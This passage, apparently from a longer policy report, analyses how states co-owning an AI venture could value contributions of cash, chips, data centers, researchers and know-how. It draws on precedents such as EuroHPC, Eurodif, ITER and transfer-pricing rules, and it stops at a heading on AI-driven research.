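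EuroHPC is now extending its work to AI gigafactories, which are data centers big enough to train and run very large models. Open Future's *Council Regulation amending the EuroHPC Regulation* (2026) describes how the EU can own part of the gigafactories' computing time and pass it on to European startups. According to a paper from the Council of the European Union (2025), when the EU contributes by buying time in advance, that time should be worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure. For a gigafactory with 4 billion euros of infrastructure, that would be up to 680 million euros.

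However, payment in computing time doesn't always earn a state anything. Countries may also volunteer spare time on their machines for EuroHPC to distribute. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), this doesn't count as a contribution. Whether computing time counts therefore depends on what the members agreed.

Computing time is easy to divide because two users can't have the same hour, but copying a finished model costs almost nothing, and giving C a copy leaves A's intact. If the members share one data center, they can still ration time on the model. If C has its own data center, A can get six times as much use only if the treaty limits C's use. A might want that limit, because the model gives A no advantage over competitors who also have it. But helping to pay for a model doesn't obviously make a state deserve to keep it from its partners.

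Intelsat didn't allocate use by ownership. Its agreement required it to charge every applicant the same rate for the same type of use, so a member's share brought it a return on capital but no discount on use. CERN goes further and publishes its scientific results, so physicists in countries that pay nothing can read them.

### Eurodif and the missing uranium

Even a written right to use something may be worth little if another state controls it. In 1973, France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran set up Eurodif, a company to enrich uranium for nuclear power at a plant in France. According to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, the shah lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the plant, in return for the right to buy 10% of the enriched uranium. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment.

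After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new leaders weren't interested in nuclear power at first and canceled the agreement. Iran wanted its loan back with interest, while France argued that Iran owed money for the services it had canceled. The dispute reached the French courts in *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif* (2021), where the claimants tried to freeze the loan repayments while they sued for damages.

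The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran got $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. If all of it arrived that year, the loan had earned about 2.8% a year. American consumer prices were by then about 2.8 times their 1974 level, so Iran recovered less than 60% of the loan's original purchasing power.

By then Iran wanted nuclear fuel again and asked for uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990 and refused to deliver, and Iran never received any fuel from Eurodif. Iran still indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif, through a 40% stake in Sofidif, which held 25% of Eurodif (Federation of American Scientists, *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*). The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs later explained that, under the 1991 agreements, Iran had no right to take enriched uranium and no access to the technology.

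Iran canceled the agreement itself, and other governments had reason to worry about its nuclear program, so the refusal may have been justified. That should worry a state that pays for AI, because if the host country comes to distrust a member, it can give equally serious reasons for withholding a powerful model. The host might even be right to do so, since a state can deserve the use of something that is too dangerous to hand over.

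Eurodif's structure made a refusal easier. According to Arms Control Today, only French law governed the plant, whereas a similar company, Urenco, operates under an agreement between Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. France's partners also had no access to the enrichment technology, so they could struggle to judge decisions about the plant.

EuroHPC gives its members more protection. Under the European Union regulation, whoever hosts a machine must sign an agreement to provide access to it, and the EU's Court of Justice can settle disputes. The members of an AI venture could also keep copies of the model in several countries. This would make it harder for one host to cut the others off, but would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

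### How often do states pay to own?

EuroHPC comes closest to the contribution rule, since what a country pays toward a machine determines how much computing time it gets. Elsewhere, shares often match payments for another reason. In Intelsat, a member's use of the system determined both its share and its payment, and in the IMF, the size of a member's economy largely determines both. These examples support the idea that members with larger shares should pay more, but offer little support for letting a state buy as large a share as it can afford.

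Ordinary companies offer a precedent for proportional ownership. They are far more common than treaty organizations, and their new shares normally go to whoever pays for them. But a company's shareholders live under governments that can tax their profits, regulate its product and break up the company. States that own an AI venture together have no government above them. A venture modeled on a company would need some substitute for those controls, such as a profit cap or votes for states that didn't pay.

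Practice also can't settle what states deserve, because these rules came out of bargaining. The United States accepted less power over Intelsat in 1973 partly because it had promised in 1964 to renegotiate. Intelsat does show that states will sometimes pay without the prospect of unlimited profit. Its charges in the 1960s were meant to cover costs, repay the members' capital and give them an adequate return, and by 1969 its satellites provided global service. But the members had planned to spend 200 million dollars on the satellites, and states that have to find hundreds of billions for an AI venture may ask for more in return.

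## Putting a value on cash, chips and data centers

Before the contribution rule can assign ownership percentages, the members must convert everything each state puts in to a single number. Cash is easy to compare between states, because a dollar from Japan buys the same chip as a dollar from Canada. It is harder to compare over time, because a dollar paid when the venture has only a plan does not make the same contribution as one paid after it has a working model.

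### Early and late money

Suppose two founding states pay 10 billion dollars each and own 50% each. Five years later the venture has a promising model, and investors value it at 90 billion. A third state now pays 10 billion for newly issued shares. Counting the new cash, the venture is worth 100 billion, so the newcomer gets 10% and the founders fall to 45% each. If ownership depended only on total money paid, each state would own a third.

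Each founder's share has fallen from 50% to 45%, but its stake is still worth 45 billion because the newcomer's 10 billion raised the venture's total value from 90 billion to 100 billion. If the three held equal shares instead, each founder's stake would fall to 33.3 billion, and the newcomer would get a stake worth 33.3 billion for its 10 billion.

Write V for the venture's value just before the newcomer pays, c for the newcomer's payment, and P for everything the earlier members paid. At the market price the newcomer gets

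c / (V + c)

and under the contribution rule it gets

c / (P + c)

These are equal only if V = P, meaning the venture is worth what its members have spent on it. If this venture had gone badly and was worth only 5 billion, the newcomer's 10 billion would buy two thirds of it at the market price. The contribution rule would still offer only a third, worth 5 billion. No sensible government would pay 10 billion for that, so the venture would struggle to raise money when it most needed it.

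A defender of proportional ownership can convert early dollars into late ones. If each of the founders' dollars counts as 4.5 of today's, the contributions become 45, 45 and 10, and dividing ownership in proportion to them gives the market shares. This leaves open whether the founders deserve that conversion rate.

The founders can't justify limiting the newcomer to a 10% share just because they waited longer. At 5% annual interest, each founder's payment would count as about 12.8 billion after five years, and the newcomer would own 28%. The interest rate would have to be 35% a year to reduce that share to 10%.

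The founders have a stronger argument if they appeal to what their money achieved. It paid for the model and the newcomer's money didn't, so the newcomer doesn't seem to deserve any of the value that existed before it joined. This supports giving the newcomer 10%, as long as the founders created the 90 billion in value. But suppose the venture was worth 45 billion until Washington cut off foreign access to American models, and its value then doubled overnight. A newcomer that paid its 10 billion the day before would have got 18.2% instead of 10%, though neither it nor the founders did anything overnight to deserve the difference.

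So what the founders deserve supports giving them more than a third each, but not 45% in particular. A better argument for the market price is that the newcomer agreed to it. This argument is weaker if the founders kept the newcomer out at the start, as the members did with state D. If the founders turn away a state that offers 10 billion on the first day, and later let it buy in only at the 90-billion valuation, their decision leaves it with 10% instead of a third for the same 10 billion.

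Someone also has to set the 90 billion valuation. A private company gets its valuation by bargaining with investors who can walk away. A venture owned by governments may have no such investors, and its founders would gain by naming a high figure. At a valuation of 190 billion, the newcomer would get 5%. An accounting formula like Intelsat's, based on original cost minus depreciation, would set the value too low. If the founders spent 12 billion on chips that have since lost half their value and 8 billion on salaries, the formula would value the venture at 6 billion and give the newcomer 62.5%, because it would count the model as worth nothing. Selling a small part of the venture to private investors would produce a more believable price.

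### Four ways to value hardware

Contributions in kind raise the same difficulty from the first day, because the members could value a chip or a data center in at least four ways.

- **Purchase cost** is what the state paid for it, perhaps with something taken off for age.
- **Market rental price** is what the venture would have to pay to rent the same equipment for the same period.
- **Replacement cost** is what it would cost today to buy something that does the same work.
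- **Value to the venture** is its marginal product, or what the venture would lose without it.

The third premise, that states deserve something for helping to produce a result, seems to support valuing each contribution by what it adds to the venture. But these marginal products often add up to more than there is to divide, as they did for the chips and the researchers. Nobody can observe them either, so the members would have to estimate, for example, how good a model they would have built with a tenth fewer chips.

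Purchase cost is easy to check against an invoice, but it rewards a state for overpaying. Rental price and replacement cost are better because they measure what the state saved the venture. If the venture could have rented the same chips for 2 billion dollars, C's chips saved it 2 billion, whether C paid one billion for them or three. This amount is less than the full difference the chips made to the venture, but unlike that difference, it can be added up across members. The method works only if the venture could have rented or bought the chips on the market.

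### What chips rent for

Sellers quote rents per GPU-hour, which is one hour's use of a graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. Nvidia's B200, a recent and powerful one, rented for $8.92 an hour in early December 2026 on the index of Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, up from $6.38 three months earlier. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the same chip at $6.62, up from $5.52. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) gives both sets of figures in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*. Ornn's December figure is more than a third higher than SemiAnalysis's. Ornn's figure was $2.31 in early March, so the rent on its index nearly quadrupled in nine months.

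Prices for the H100, an older Nvidia chip, vary even more. In July, IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found offers from $1.38 an hour on small marketplaces to $12.29 at the largest cloud companies for functionally the same chip. Some of the difference is presumably for reliability and support. Advertised prices also differ from what customers pay. In mid-October, the middle advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual deals was at $2.74, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

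These differences would change ownership shares a lot. Suppose A pays 60 billion dollars in cash, B pays 30 billion, and C contributes a billion H100-hours. C would own 1.5% of the venture at the lowest July price and 12% at the highest.

A treaty could reduce the arguments by naming a price index in advance. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one that combines a weighted average of prices from large clouds, smaller specialist clouds, marketplaces and brokers with surveys of what customers pay under contract. The members would also have to choose a contract length. SemiAnalysis says in *The Great GPU Shortage* that it tracks separate prices for terms from on-demand rental up to five years. A venture that needs chips for years should use one of the longer terms, and averaging the price over several months would stop a member from timing its delivery to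 catch a peak. Members whose own companies sell large amounts of computing power would still have some ability and an incentive to influence the index.

None of these prices measures the value of the work the chips do. Sellers of AI models charge by the token, a short piece of text, and *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell. A state that supplied chips that year therefore made a more expensive contribution, but not obviously a more valuable one.

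### How fast do chips lose value?

When a state permanently transfers a chip, the members have to estimate how many useful years it has left. Investors have argued about this since late 2025, when Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that AI chips last longer than they do.

A company that buys a chip for $30,000 spreads the cost over the chip's expected life, subtracting $5,000 a year from its profit if it expects the chip to last six years, or $10,000 a year if it expects three. The longer estimate raises reported profit by $5,000 a year for the first three years, even though the company spent the same money on the same chip. Burry thought long lives made no sense when Nvidia brings out better chips every two or three years. The companies themselves disagreed about how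 long servers last. At the start of 2025, Meta lengthened its estimate for most of its servers to five and a half years, while Amazon cut its estimate for some of its servers from six years to five.

The market then went against Burry, at least for a while. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the H100's rent had risen 22% in a single month, from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour. The chip had come out in September 2022, so by Burry's reasoning it should have been nearly worthless by then. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips were renting old ones.

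Over a longer period the evidence is more mixed. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* compares the median advertised rent in October 2024 and November 2026 for chips of different ages. It rose from $2.12 to $5.45 for chips released in 2024 or later and from $1.35 to $1.60 for those released from 2020 to 2023, but fell from $1.77 to $1.06 for older chips. These figures are rough because the mix of sellers and models changed over the two years, but they suggest that chips do lose value eventually, and later than Burry expected.

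High rents for old chips may also reflect only a shortage of chips. If supply catches up, the oldest chips will probably lose their customers first. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers already see some AI startups quietly trying to sublet computing power they had committed to rent. Burry could therefore still be right about the chips companies are buying now.

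To see how much this matters for ownership, suppose C bought a chip for $30,000 in 2023 and gives it to the venture at the end of 2026. If the chip works for three more years and is busy 80% of the time, it will run for about 21,000 hours. It could earn $2.74 an hour, but that price includes electricity, a building and technicians. If those cost the venture $1 an hour, the chip alone is worth $1.74 an hour at first. For the replacement cost, assume a new chip costs $40,000 and does two and a half times as much work.

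| Method | Credit for the used chip |
|---|---|
| Purchase cost | $30,000 |
| Purchase cost, written off over six years | $15,000 |
| Purchase cost, written off over three years | $0 |
| Rental price, if rents stay the same | $36,600 |
| Rental price, if rents fall by a third each year | $19,500 |
| Replacement cost | $16,000 |

The table omits value to the venture because it could be almost any amount. A chip that is incompatible with the venture's software is worth nothing to it, while a batch of chips that lets a training run finish before a rival's might be worth many times its rental price.

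The gap between purchase cost and rental price can be larger for a new chip. *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a December report on the Chinese financial site 中财网, says cloud companies were recovering what they paid for their chips in about nine months. If rents held at that level for three years, a state that rented a chip to the venture in exchange for shares would get about four times as much credit as one that bought the same chip and was credited with its purchase price.

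The members can avoid guessing how long a chip will last by crediting its use as it happens. C would keep its chips, the venture would record how many hours it used them each month, and C would get credit for those hours at that month's rent. If the chips became obsolete, the venture would stop using them and C would stop earning shares. C would bear the risk of the chips losing value, which seems reasonable, since C chose them.

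### Cheap electricity, scarce chips and an off switch

A data center is harder to value than a chip, partly because electricity makes up so much of its running costs. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times what it does in the United States and China, according to a European Commission report described in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026).

A data center that draws one gigawatt all year would have an electricity bill of about $440 million in a country where electricity costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and about $1.3 billion in a country where it costs 15 cents. If the members credited hosts with what they spend, the second host would receive three times as much credit for electricity as the first, even if the two data centers were identical and did the same calculations. Crediting each host with the market rent for its computing time would treat them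 equally.

Suppose that electricity in the first country really costs 15 cents and its government pays the other 10. The subsidy costs the government about 880 million dollars a year, and it can fairly say that the venture benefits. If the members credit the host with the market rent for finished computing time, they have already counted the subsidy, because that rent covers electricity. If they credit the building and the electricity separately, they should value the electricity at 15 cents and subtract what the venture paid. Doing both would credit the host twice for the same power.

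Export controls widen the differences between the four methods' valuations, because a chip can have a different price where governments restrict its sale. Suppose a chip costs $40,000 in the United States and $80,000 in a country that can get only a few. If that country buys some at the higher price and sends them to a venture in Texas, valuing them at purchase cost would credit the country with twice what the venture would have paid in the United States. If the venture is in the restricted country instead, a chip from the United States could save it $80,000, or provide something it could not have bought at any price.

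That second case gives exporters a bad incentive. A government could restrict exports, wait for the price to rise abroad, and then contribute its own chips at the new price, gaining ownership for creating the shortage. Armstrong's treatment of oil also applies, since part of the $80,000 is a scarcity rent that nobody earned. The members could limit each member's credit to its domestic price, though a member that had to pay $80,000 would find that hard to accept.

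Controls can also lower prices elsewhere. In November 2026, on-demand rents dipped briefly after the United States restricted the supply of advanced chips to data centers that serve Chinese users. One cloud executive, quoted by Сизов, estimated that perhaps a gigawatt of computing would return to the market. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, thinks the restrictions may free up capacity for American developers in the short term, and notes that SpaceX had cut its rent for chips of the B200's generation from $15.50 an hour to about $11. The same policy can therefore raise the value of one member's chips and lower the value of another's, even if neither has bought or sold anything.

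The hardest case is a data center that its host can switch off or take back. Purchase cost would credit the host with the whole building, but the host has only lent it. Suppose its computing time is worth a billion dollars a year, the venture wants it for five years, and there is a 20% chance at the end of each year that the host withdraws. The venture can then expect

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ = 3.36

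years of use, worth 3.36 billion dollars instead of 5 billion. The real loss may be greater, because a host that pulls out in the middle of a training run could also waste what everyone else has paid for.

Monthly credit also helps here, since the host earns nothing for months it doesn't supply, but the host can still threaten to withdraw. After three years the venture's models, data and staff may depend on its data center, and the other members might accept almost any terms to keep it running. As Iran found with Eurodif, a stake gives a partner little protection when the plant is in another country. The members could require hosts to give up some shares if they withdraw without cause, but a host that wanted the finished model badly enough might accept that loss.

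Paying in cash would avoid most of this. IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe's Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026) explains that the Czech Republic is contributing 7.37 million euros towards LUMI-AI, the successor to the Finnish supercomputer LUMI. It will get access to LUMI-AI in return. An AI venture could also accept only money and buy its own machines. A state with chips to spare would sell them to the venture and pay in the proceeds. The members would still argue about the price of the chips, but the venture could refuse a bad offer and buy from someone else. It loses that option when only one member can supply what it needs, and that member is likely to insist on contributing in kind.

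### ITER's fixed credits

ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France, has had to credit its members for things that are harder to price than chips. Members contribute mainly by building parts of the machine. The EU is responsible for about 45% of the construction, and China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States for about 9% each. A superconducting magnet as tall as a five-story building has no market price, and the same part costs different amounts to make in India and in Germany.

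The members therefore agreed in advance what each component would count for. They express the values in a unit equal to a thousand dollars at January 1989 prices, so that inflation and exchange rates don't change anyone's credit. A member earns the credit as its component passes agreed milestones. If a member spends 300 million dollars on a component that counts for 100 million, it still gets credit for 100 million and covers the other 200 million. If it builds the component for 60 million, it keeps the saving.

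The United States first expected to spend about 1.1 billion dollars on its part of ITER. By 2014 it expected to spend about 4 billion, but its share of the project remained about 9%. If the members had valued contributions at purchase cost, and nobody else's costs had risen, the US share would have grown to about 26% for supplying the same components.

Fixed credits suit the argument from desert quite well. A magnet does the same work in the reactor whatever it cost, so it is fair to give it the same credit, and a supplier gains nothing by wasting money. Fixed credits also give suppliers a reason to save, and members don't have to audit each other's factories.

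The system is less fair when an overrun isn't the supplier's fault. If ITER's central team changes a design after a factory has started work, the supplier may have to pay for a decision it didn't make. ITER's members later set up a reserve fund to cover some of these changes. Delays and defects also hurt every member, because the machine is assembled in a fixed order. In 2022 ITER announced faults in large components already at the site, and the repairs delayed work on parts other members had delivered in good condition.

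An AI venture could copy ITER's principle, but it would need to fix something other than a price for a particular chip. ITER's values could last for decades because nobody else was buying its magnets. Suppose that in March 2026 C had promised B200 computing time at a fixed credit of $2.31 an hour. By December it could have rented out the chips for $8.92 an hour, and would have been tempted to find a reason not to deliver. If rents had fallen instead, C would have hurried to supply as many hours as the treaty allowed. Shorter agreements would help, as would a credit for a set amount of computation finished by a certain date, which C could supply with whatever chips were cheapest.

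ITER's numbers also matter less, because its credits only show whether a member has done its part. They aren't used to divide profit, and every member gets access to the technology, whichever components it built.

### Computing exchanged for company shares

Private AI companies count computing power when dividing ownership. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and eventually committed about 13 billion dollars, much of it reportedly as credit for Microsoft's own cloud. When OpenAI reorganized, Microsoft's 27% stake was worth about 135 billion dollars, roughly ten times its commitment. Amazon and Google have likewise invested in Anthropic while selling it computing power.

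Deals like these put a price on computing in shares, as a joint AI venture would have to. Their headline figures are less informative than they seem, because the two sides negotiate the price of the shares and the price of the computing together. Suppose a cloud company gives a startup 10 billion dollars of credit at list price for a 10% stake. That values the startup at 90 billion before the deal. If the startup could have rented the same computing elsewhere for 7 billion, the deal values it at only 63 billion. Both sides may be content with either valuation, because the shares and computing exchanged are the same.

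In a joint AI venture, members who pay the same cash price per share lose out if another member's computing is overvalued. Company shareholders face the same problem, and EU law generally requires an independent expert's report when a public company issues shares for something other than cash. States could adopt the same rule, with an expert whom no single member can appoint or dismiss.

Deals like these also show how cash can return to the investor. Suppose A is the United States, and A and B each pay 10 billion dollars, but A insists that the venture spend 8 billion of A's money with an American cloud company. If another supplier would have charged 6 billion for the same computing, the venture has overpaid by 2 billion. It has effectively received only 8 billion from A, so A should own 44.4% instead of half. If 8 billion was a fair price for the computing, A's money was as useful as B's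 and equal shares are right, even though A's economy gets most of its payment back. The third premise concerns what a contribution did for the venture, so it doesn't matter that A may have given up less than B. The members could guard against overpaying by putting large contracts out to competitive bids.

### The European Future AI Initiative

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) raises nearly all of these difficulties. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) lists the seven states as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Founding private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chipmaker AMD, have initially committed 800 million euros over five years. The participating countries plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year on public computers, also for five years. Telecompaper reports that the lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027.

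EFAI will be a non-profit lab, so it will have no profits to divide, and nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone will own it in proportion to what they put in. The percentages below therefore only illustrate what the contribution rule would produce.

The public side plans to supply 500 million GPU-hours in total, but the announcement doesn't put a price on them. Three round prices give very different results.

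| Value of a GPU-hour | Public computing | Private money | Public share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1 | €0.5 billion | €0.8 billion | 38% |
| €2 | €1 billion | €0.8 billion | 56% |
| €4 | €2 billion | €0.8 billion | 71% |

The governments would take control from the companies if their chips were valued above €1.60 an hour, the price at which each side contributes €800 million. Plausible prices fall on both sides of that figure, depending on which chips the governments provide. At the exchange rate McNeil uses, Sarı's middle rent for the oldest chips is about €0.93 an hour, which would give the governments 37% of the venture. Ornn's December price for a B200 is about €7.80, which would give them 83%.

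The announced total of just over a billion euros seems to imply a much lower price per GPU-hour. If the total were exactly a billion and everything except the private money were computing, a GPU-hour would be worth only 40 cents. More likely, the total leaves out some of the computing or includes it at well below what a cloud company would charge.

A supply of 100 million chip-hours a year is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running nonstop. Each of the gigafactories that the EU plans to support should have at least 100,000 chips. The governments give up little beyond the cost of electricity if they mostly offer time that would otherwise go unused, but much more if they displace climate scientists who were waiting for the same machines. The market rent and the benefit to the lab would be the same in both cases.

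The seven governments would face the same problem if they had to divide the public share among themselves. Suppose Germany and Italy each supply 100 million hours, but Germany's chips are twice as fast. Their contributions are equal if measured in hours, but Germany's is twice as large if measured in calculations. Some of the hours might also come from supercomputers that the EU helped buy through EuroHPC, and a host that took credit for all the time on such a machine would be claiming the EU's contribution as its own.

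Even a price that is right in 2027 could be wrong by 2031. If the governments keep offering the same machines, and the value of an hour on them starts at €2 and falls by a fifth each year, the 500 million hours are worth about €670 million instead of €1 billion. The public side's share would then be 46% instead of 56%, and the companies would have put in more than half.

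## Putting a value on researchers and know-how

A venture also needs people who know how to train models. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that middle-sized countries build frontier models together. They suggest that members could contribute talent as well as money, computing or data, and that each member's licensing rights and access could depend on how much it provides. But nobody owns a researcher the way a country or company owns a chip, so the members have to decide which of them is contributing a researcher before they can decide how much that contribution counts.

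### Whose contribution is a researcher?

Suppose Priya studied computer science in India at public expense. She now works for a British government laboratory, which lends her to the venture for five years and keeps paying her salary. The venture's offices are in France. Priya, India, Britain and France could each claim some credit for her work.

If ownership should go to those who help produce the result, Priya has the best claim, because she does the work. But the contribution rule divides ownership among states and gives her nothing. A defender could say that her salary settles what the venture owes her, which is plausible if she earns about what other employers would pay. Suppose instead that Britain pays her $80,000 a year and a company would pay her $1 million. She then gives up $920,000 a year, while Britain gives up $80,000 and the other work she would have done for it. If the members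 credit Britain with the full $1 million, Britain gains ownership from the pay she gave up. In the extreme case, a state could conscript its best researchers, pay them nothing and still be credited with their full market salaries.

India helped too, since Priya might never have become a researcher without her degree. But the argument from desert requires a state to have chosen to fund the venture, and India paid for the degree years before the venture existed. India has a better case for compensation than for a share of the venture. In the 1970s, the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed taxing the incomes of skilled emigrants and sending the money to developing countries. India's complaint would be that Britain gained an educated worker without paying for her education, and Britain could settle it in cash. But India may not have lost, because emigrants send money home and the prospect of emigrating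 encourages more people to study.

If the members did credit India, its share of the credit for Priya would depend on how they valued her. Say India spent $50,000 on her degree fifteen years ago, which comes to about $104,000 with 5% annual interest, and Britain pays her $400,000 in salary over five years. If each state got credit for what it spent, India would get about a fifth of the total. If the members instead valued her five years of work at $5 million and credited India with $104,000 of that, India would get about 2%.

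France's claim is the weakest. It mostly lets her work there, and it gains when the venture's staff spend their salaries in its shops.

Britain claims credit for Priya because it pays her salary and goes without the other work she would have done. Crediting whichever state pays the salary is a sensible accounting rule, because only one state can claim each payment. Looser ways of counting let several states claim the same person. Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers either come from a country other than the United States and China or work in one. That count is a reasonable way to estimate whom a venture might attract, but using it to assign ownership would credit Priya to both India and Britain, and would let Canada claim a Canadian paid by a company in California.

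The venture could avoid the question by hiring Priya itself with the members' cash. No state would then get separate credit for her. This is probably the best arrangement when the venture can recruit freely, but it doesn't help a state that has good researchers and little cash.

### Salary, market pay and added value

Suppose Britain sends 100 researchers for five years, and the other states contribute $2 billion between them. At $80,000 a year each, the researchers cost $40 million, and Britain owns 2% of the venture. At $1 million a year each, the same people count for $500 million, and Britain owns 20%.

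| Yearly value of a researcher | Credit for 100 researchers over five years | Share beside $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $10 million | 0.5% |
| $80,000 | $40 million | 2% |
| $400,000 | $200 million | 9.1% |
| $1 million | $500 million | 20% |
| $1.5 million | $750 million | 27.3% |

If researchers are valued at their salaries at home, each state's contribution is easy to check against a payroll. But if Britain paid its researchers $80,000 a year and India paid equally good ones $20,000, India would get a quarter of Britain's credit for the same work. That is hard to reconcile with the premise that states deserve something for helping to produce a result.

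Using market pay gives the two teams the same value, because it measures what the venture would have to spend to hire people as good. This can be far more than $1 million for leading researchers. In the summer of 2025, Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke, who was 24, about $250 million over four years. OpenAI's stock awards reportedly averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, including many employees who weren't researchers. Governments pay much less. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised research posts at roughly £65,000 to £145,000.

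At Deitke's reported rate, a state that lent the venture one researcher for five years would be credited with $312.5 million. If the other states put in $2 billion, that state would own 13.5% of the venture. The other members would have good reason to object. Companies pay so much partly because their researchers direct enormous amounts of computing. Someone who makes a $10 billion training run 1% more efficient saves $100 million, but the same discovery saves only $1 million on a $100 million run. A venture with fewer chips than Meta therefore shouldn't value its researchers at what Meta pays.

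The members could instead try to measure what each researcher adds. Suppose someone on Britain's team finds a way to halve the cost of a $1 billion training run. She has saved the venture $500 million, as much as the whole team's market pay for five years. But if a rival laboratory would have published the same method a week later, in time for the run, she has saved the venture almost nothing. Her discovery may also have depended on experiments that used another member's chips. Nobody can know these things when the states sign the treaty, and the members may still disagree about them afterwards.

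A fixed credit for each grade of researcher, like those ITER gives for components, would be more practical. If everyone in Priya's grade counted for $400,000 a year, Britain would own 9.1%, and an Indian team of the same size and grade would earn the same credit. States would be tempted to send the weakest people who qualified, so the venture would need to interview candidates and be free to reject them.

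### How tax authorities value know-how

Multinational companies face a similar problem when their subsidiaries develop technology together. A group can reduce its taxes by undervaluing the contribution of a subsidiary in a high-tax country, because more of the profit then goes to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Tax authorities therefore ask what independent companies would have agreed to.

The OECD (2022), an organization of mostly rich countries, advises in its guidelines on pricing within company groups that each participant's share of the contributions to a "cost contribution arrangement" should match its share of the expected benefits. In one example, company A expects 75% of the benefits and company B 25%. A contributes existing technology worth 10 million and B contributes techniques worth 6 million. A should provide 75% of the 16 million total, or 12 million, so it pays B 2 million.

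Under the contribution rule, A would own 62.5% and B 37.5%, and no money would change hands. The OECD's method starts from the benefits and adjusts the payments, much as Forethought's plan starts from the founders' shares. The OECD's method is useful for valuing what the participants bring, though it can't show that a state deserves a particular share.

The OECD separates existing know-how from current research. Existing know-how is valued at what it is worth when a participant contributes it, which may be far from what it cost. Current research is valued as work, regardless of what it may lead to. By this standard, Britain would get credit for the market price of Priya's research but nothing extra if she made a great discovery. The OECD also warns that paying a research team's costs plus a modest mark-up won't always reflect what the team is worth.

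For convenience, participants may still count current research at cost if they also add what the team's owner gave up by committing it. Suppose Britain's team costs $8 million a year and could have earned a 25% mark-up on other projects. Britain gives up $2 million a year, which over five years is worth about $8.7 million in today's money at 5% interest. Adding this would raise Britain's credit from $40 million to $48.7 million, and its share from 2% to 2.4%. So counting the lost earnings makes little difference if Britain would have based its charges for other projects on its own low salaries.

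The guidelines are also stricter than the contribution rule about who can be an owner. A company that does the research but receives no rights in the result is a supplier and should get a fee. A company that puts in money qualifies as an owner only if it can control the risks it takes and actually makes the decisions about them. By that standard, a state that sent 10 billion dollars and left every decision to others might not qualify for a share.

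In the United States, eCFR's *Methods to determine taxable income in connection with a cost sharing arrangement* calls the existing resources that a company brings "platform contributions" and requires the other participants to pay for their share of the value of all of them. In one example, two companies develop a vaccine together. One provides a skilled research team and laboratories, and the other pays for their use, but they agree to leave out some software that models cells, although it would probably help. Their agreement doesn't meet the rule's requirements, because participants can't exclude useful know-how. An AI venture could adopt the same principle, so that a member couldn't send researchers while holding back the tools that make them productive.

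Requiring payment for know-how doesn't make it easy to value. In 2010, Facebook let its Irish subsidiary use its technology, user relationships and brand outside the United States and Canada. Facebook valued these rights at $6.3 billion, but the American tax authority later valued them at $19.945 billion. The two sides disagreed about future revenue, how much to discount it for time and risk, and what the subsidiary could have done instead. In *Facebook, Inc. & Subsidiaries v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2025), the U.S. Tax Court judge accepted the authority's method but rejected several of the numbers it used. The resulting valuation was about $7.8 billion, according to Weaver's *A Tale of Two Wins*.

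If a state brought know-how like this to an AI venture and the other members paid $20 billion in cash, the state would own 24% at Facebook's valuation, 28% at the court's and 50% at the tax authority's. The choice of discount rate alone can produce gaps this large. Income of $10 billion in ten years is worth about $3.9 billion today at a discount rate of 10%, and $1.6 billion at 20%.

### Why states may find it harder

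Facebook and the tax authority had a court to settle their dispute, and the ruling still came almost fifteen years after the original transaction. States would have to agree to accept an arbitrator, and a powerful state might ignore a ruling it disliked. The valuation in an AI venture could also decide who controls the technology, whereas Facebook's mainly affected its tax bill because it owned its Irish subsidiary.

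Companies can also usually base a valuation on expected sales. But a state might join mainly for military security or to avoid depending on Washington, and neither goal produces revenue that an expert could forecast.

Secrecy makes know-how even harder to value. Abecassis and colleagues observe that AI developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents because they don't want to reveal crucial technical information. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. If A describes its training methods so that B and C can value them, B and C may no longer need A. The methods may also belong to a private company, in which case A's government would have to buy them before it could contribute them.

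One partial solution is to let a few trusted experts test the know-how without passing it on. They could train one small model with A's method and another without it. If the method needed 20% less computing to reach the same performance, and the venture planned to spend 10 billion dollars on training, the method could be worth up to 2 billion. The saving might be smaller, because the method may not work as well on large models. The method would also be worth less if somebody else published it before the venture finished training.

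The members could value what the experts couldn't test by borrowing a procedure from baseball salary disputes, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must choose one of the two. This discourages wild claims. An arbitrator who thought Facebook's rights were worth $7.8 billion, for example, would have chosen Facebook's $6.3 billion over the authority's $19.945 billion, so the authority would have done better with a lower figure.

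### When AI does the research

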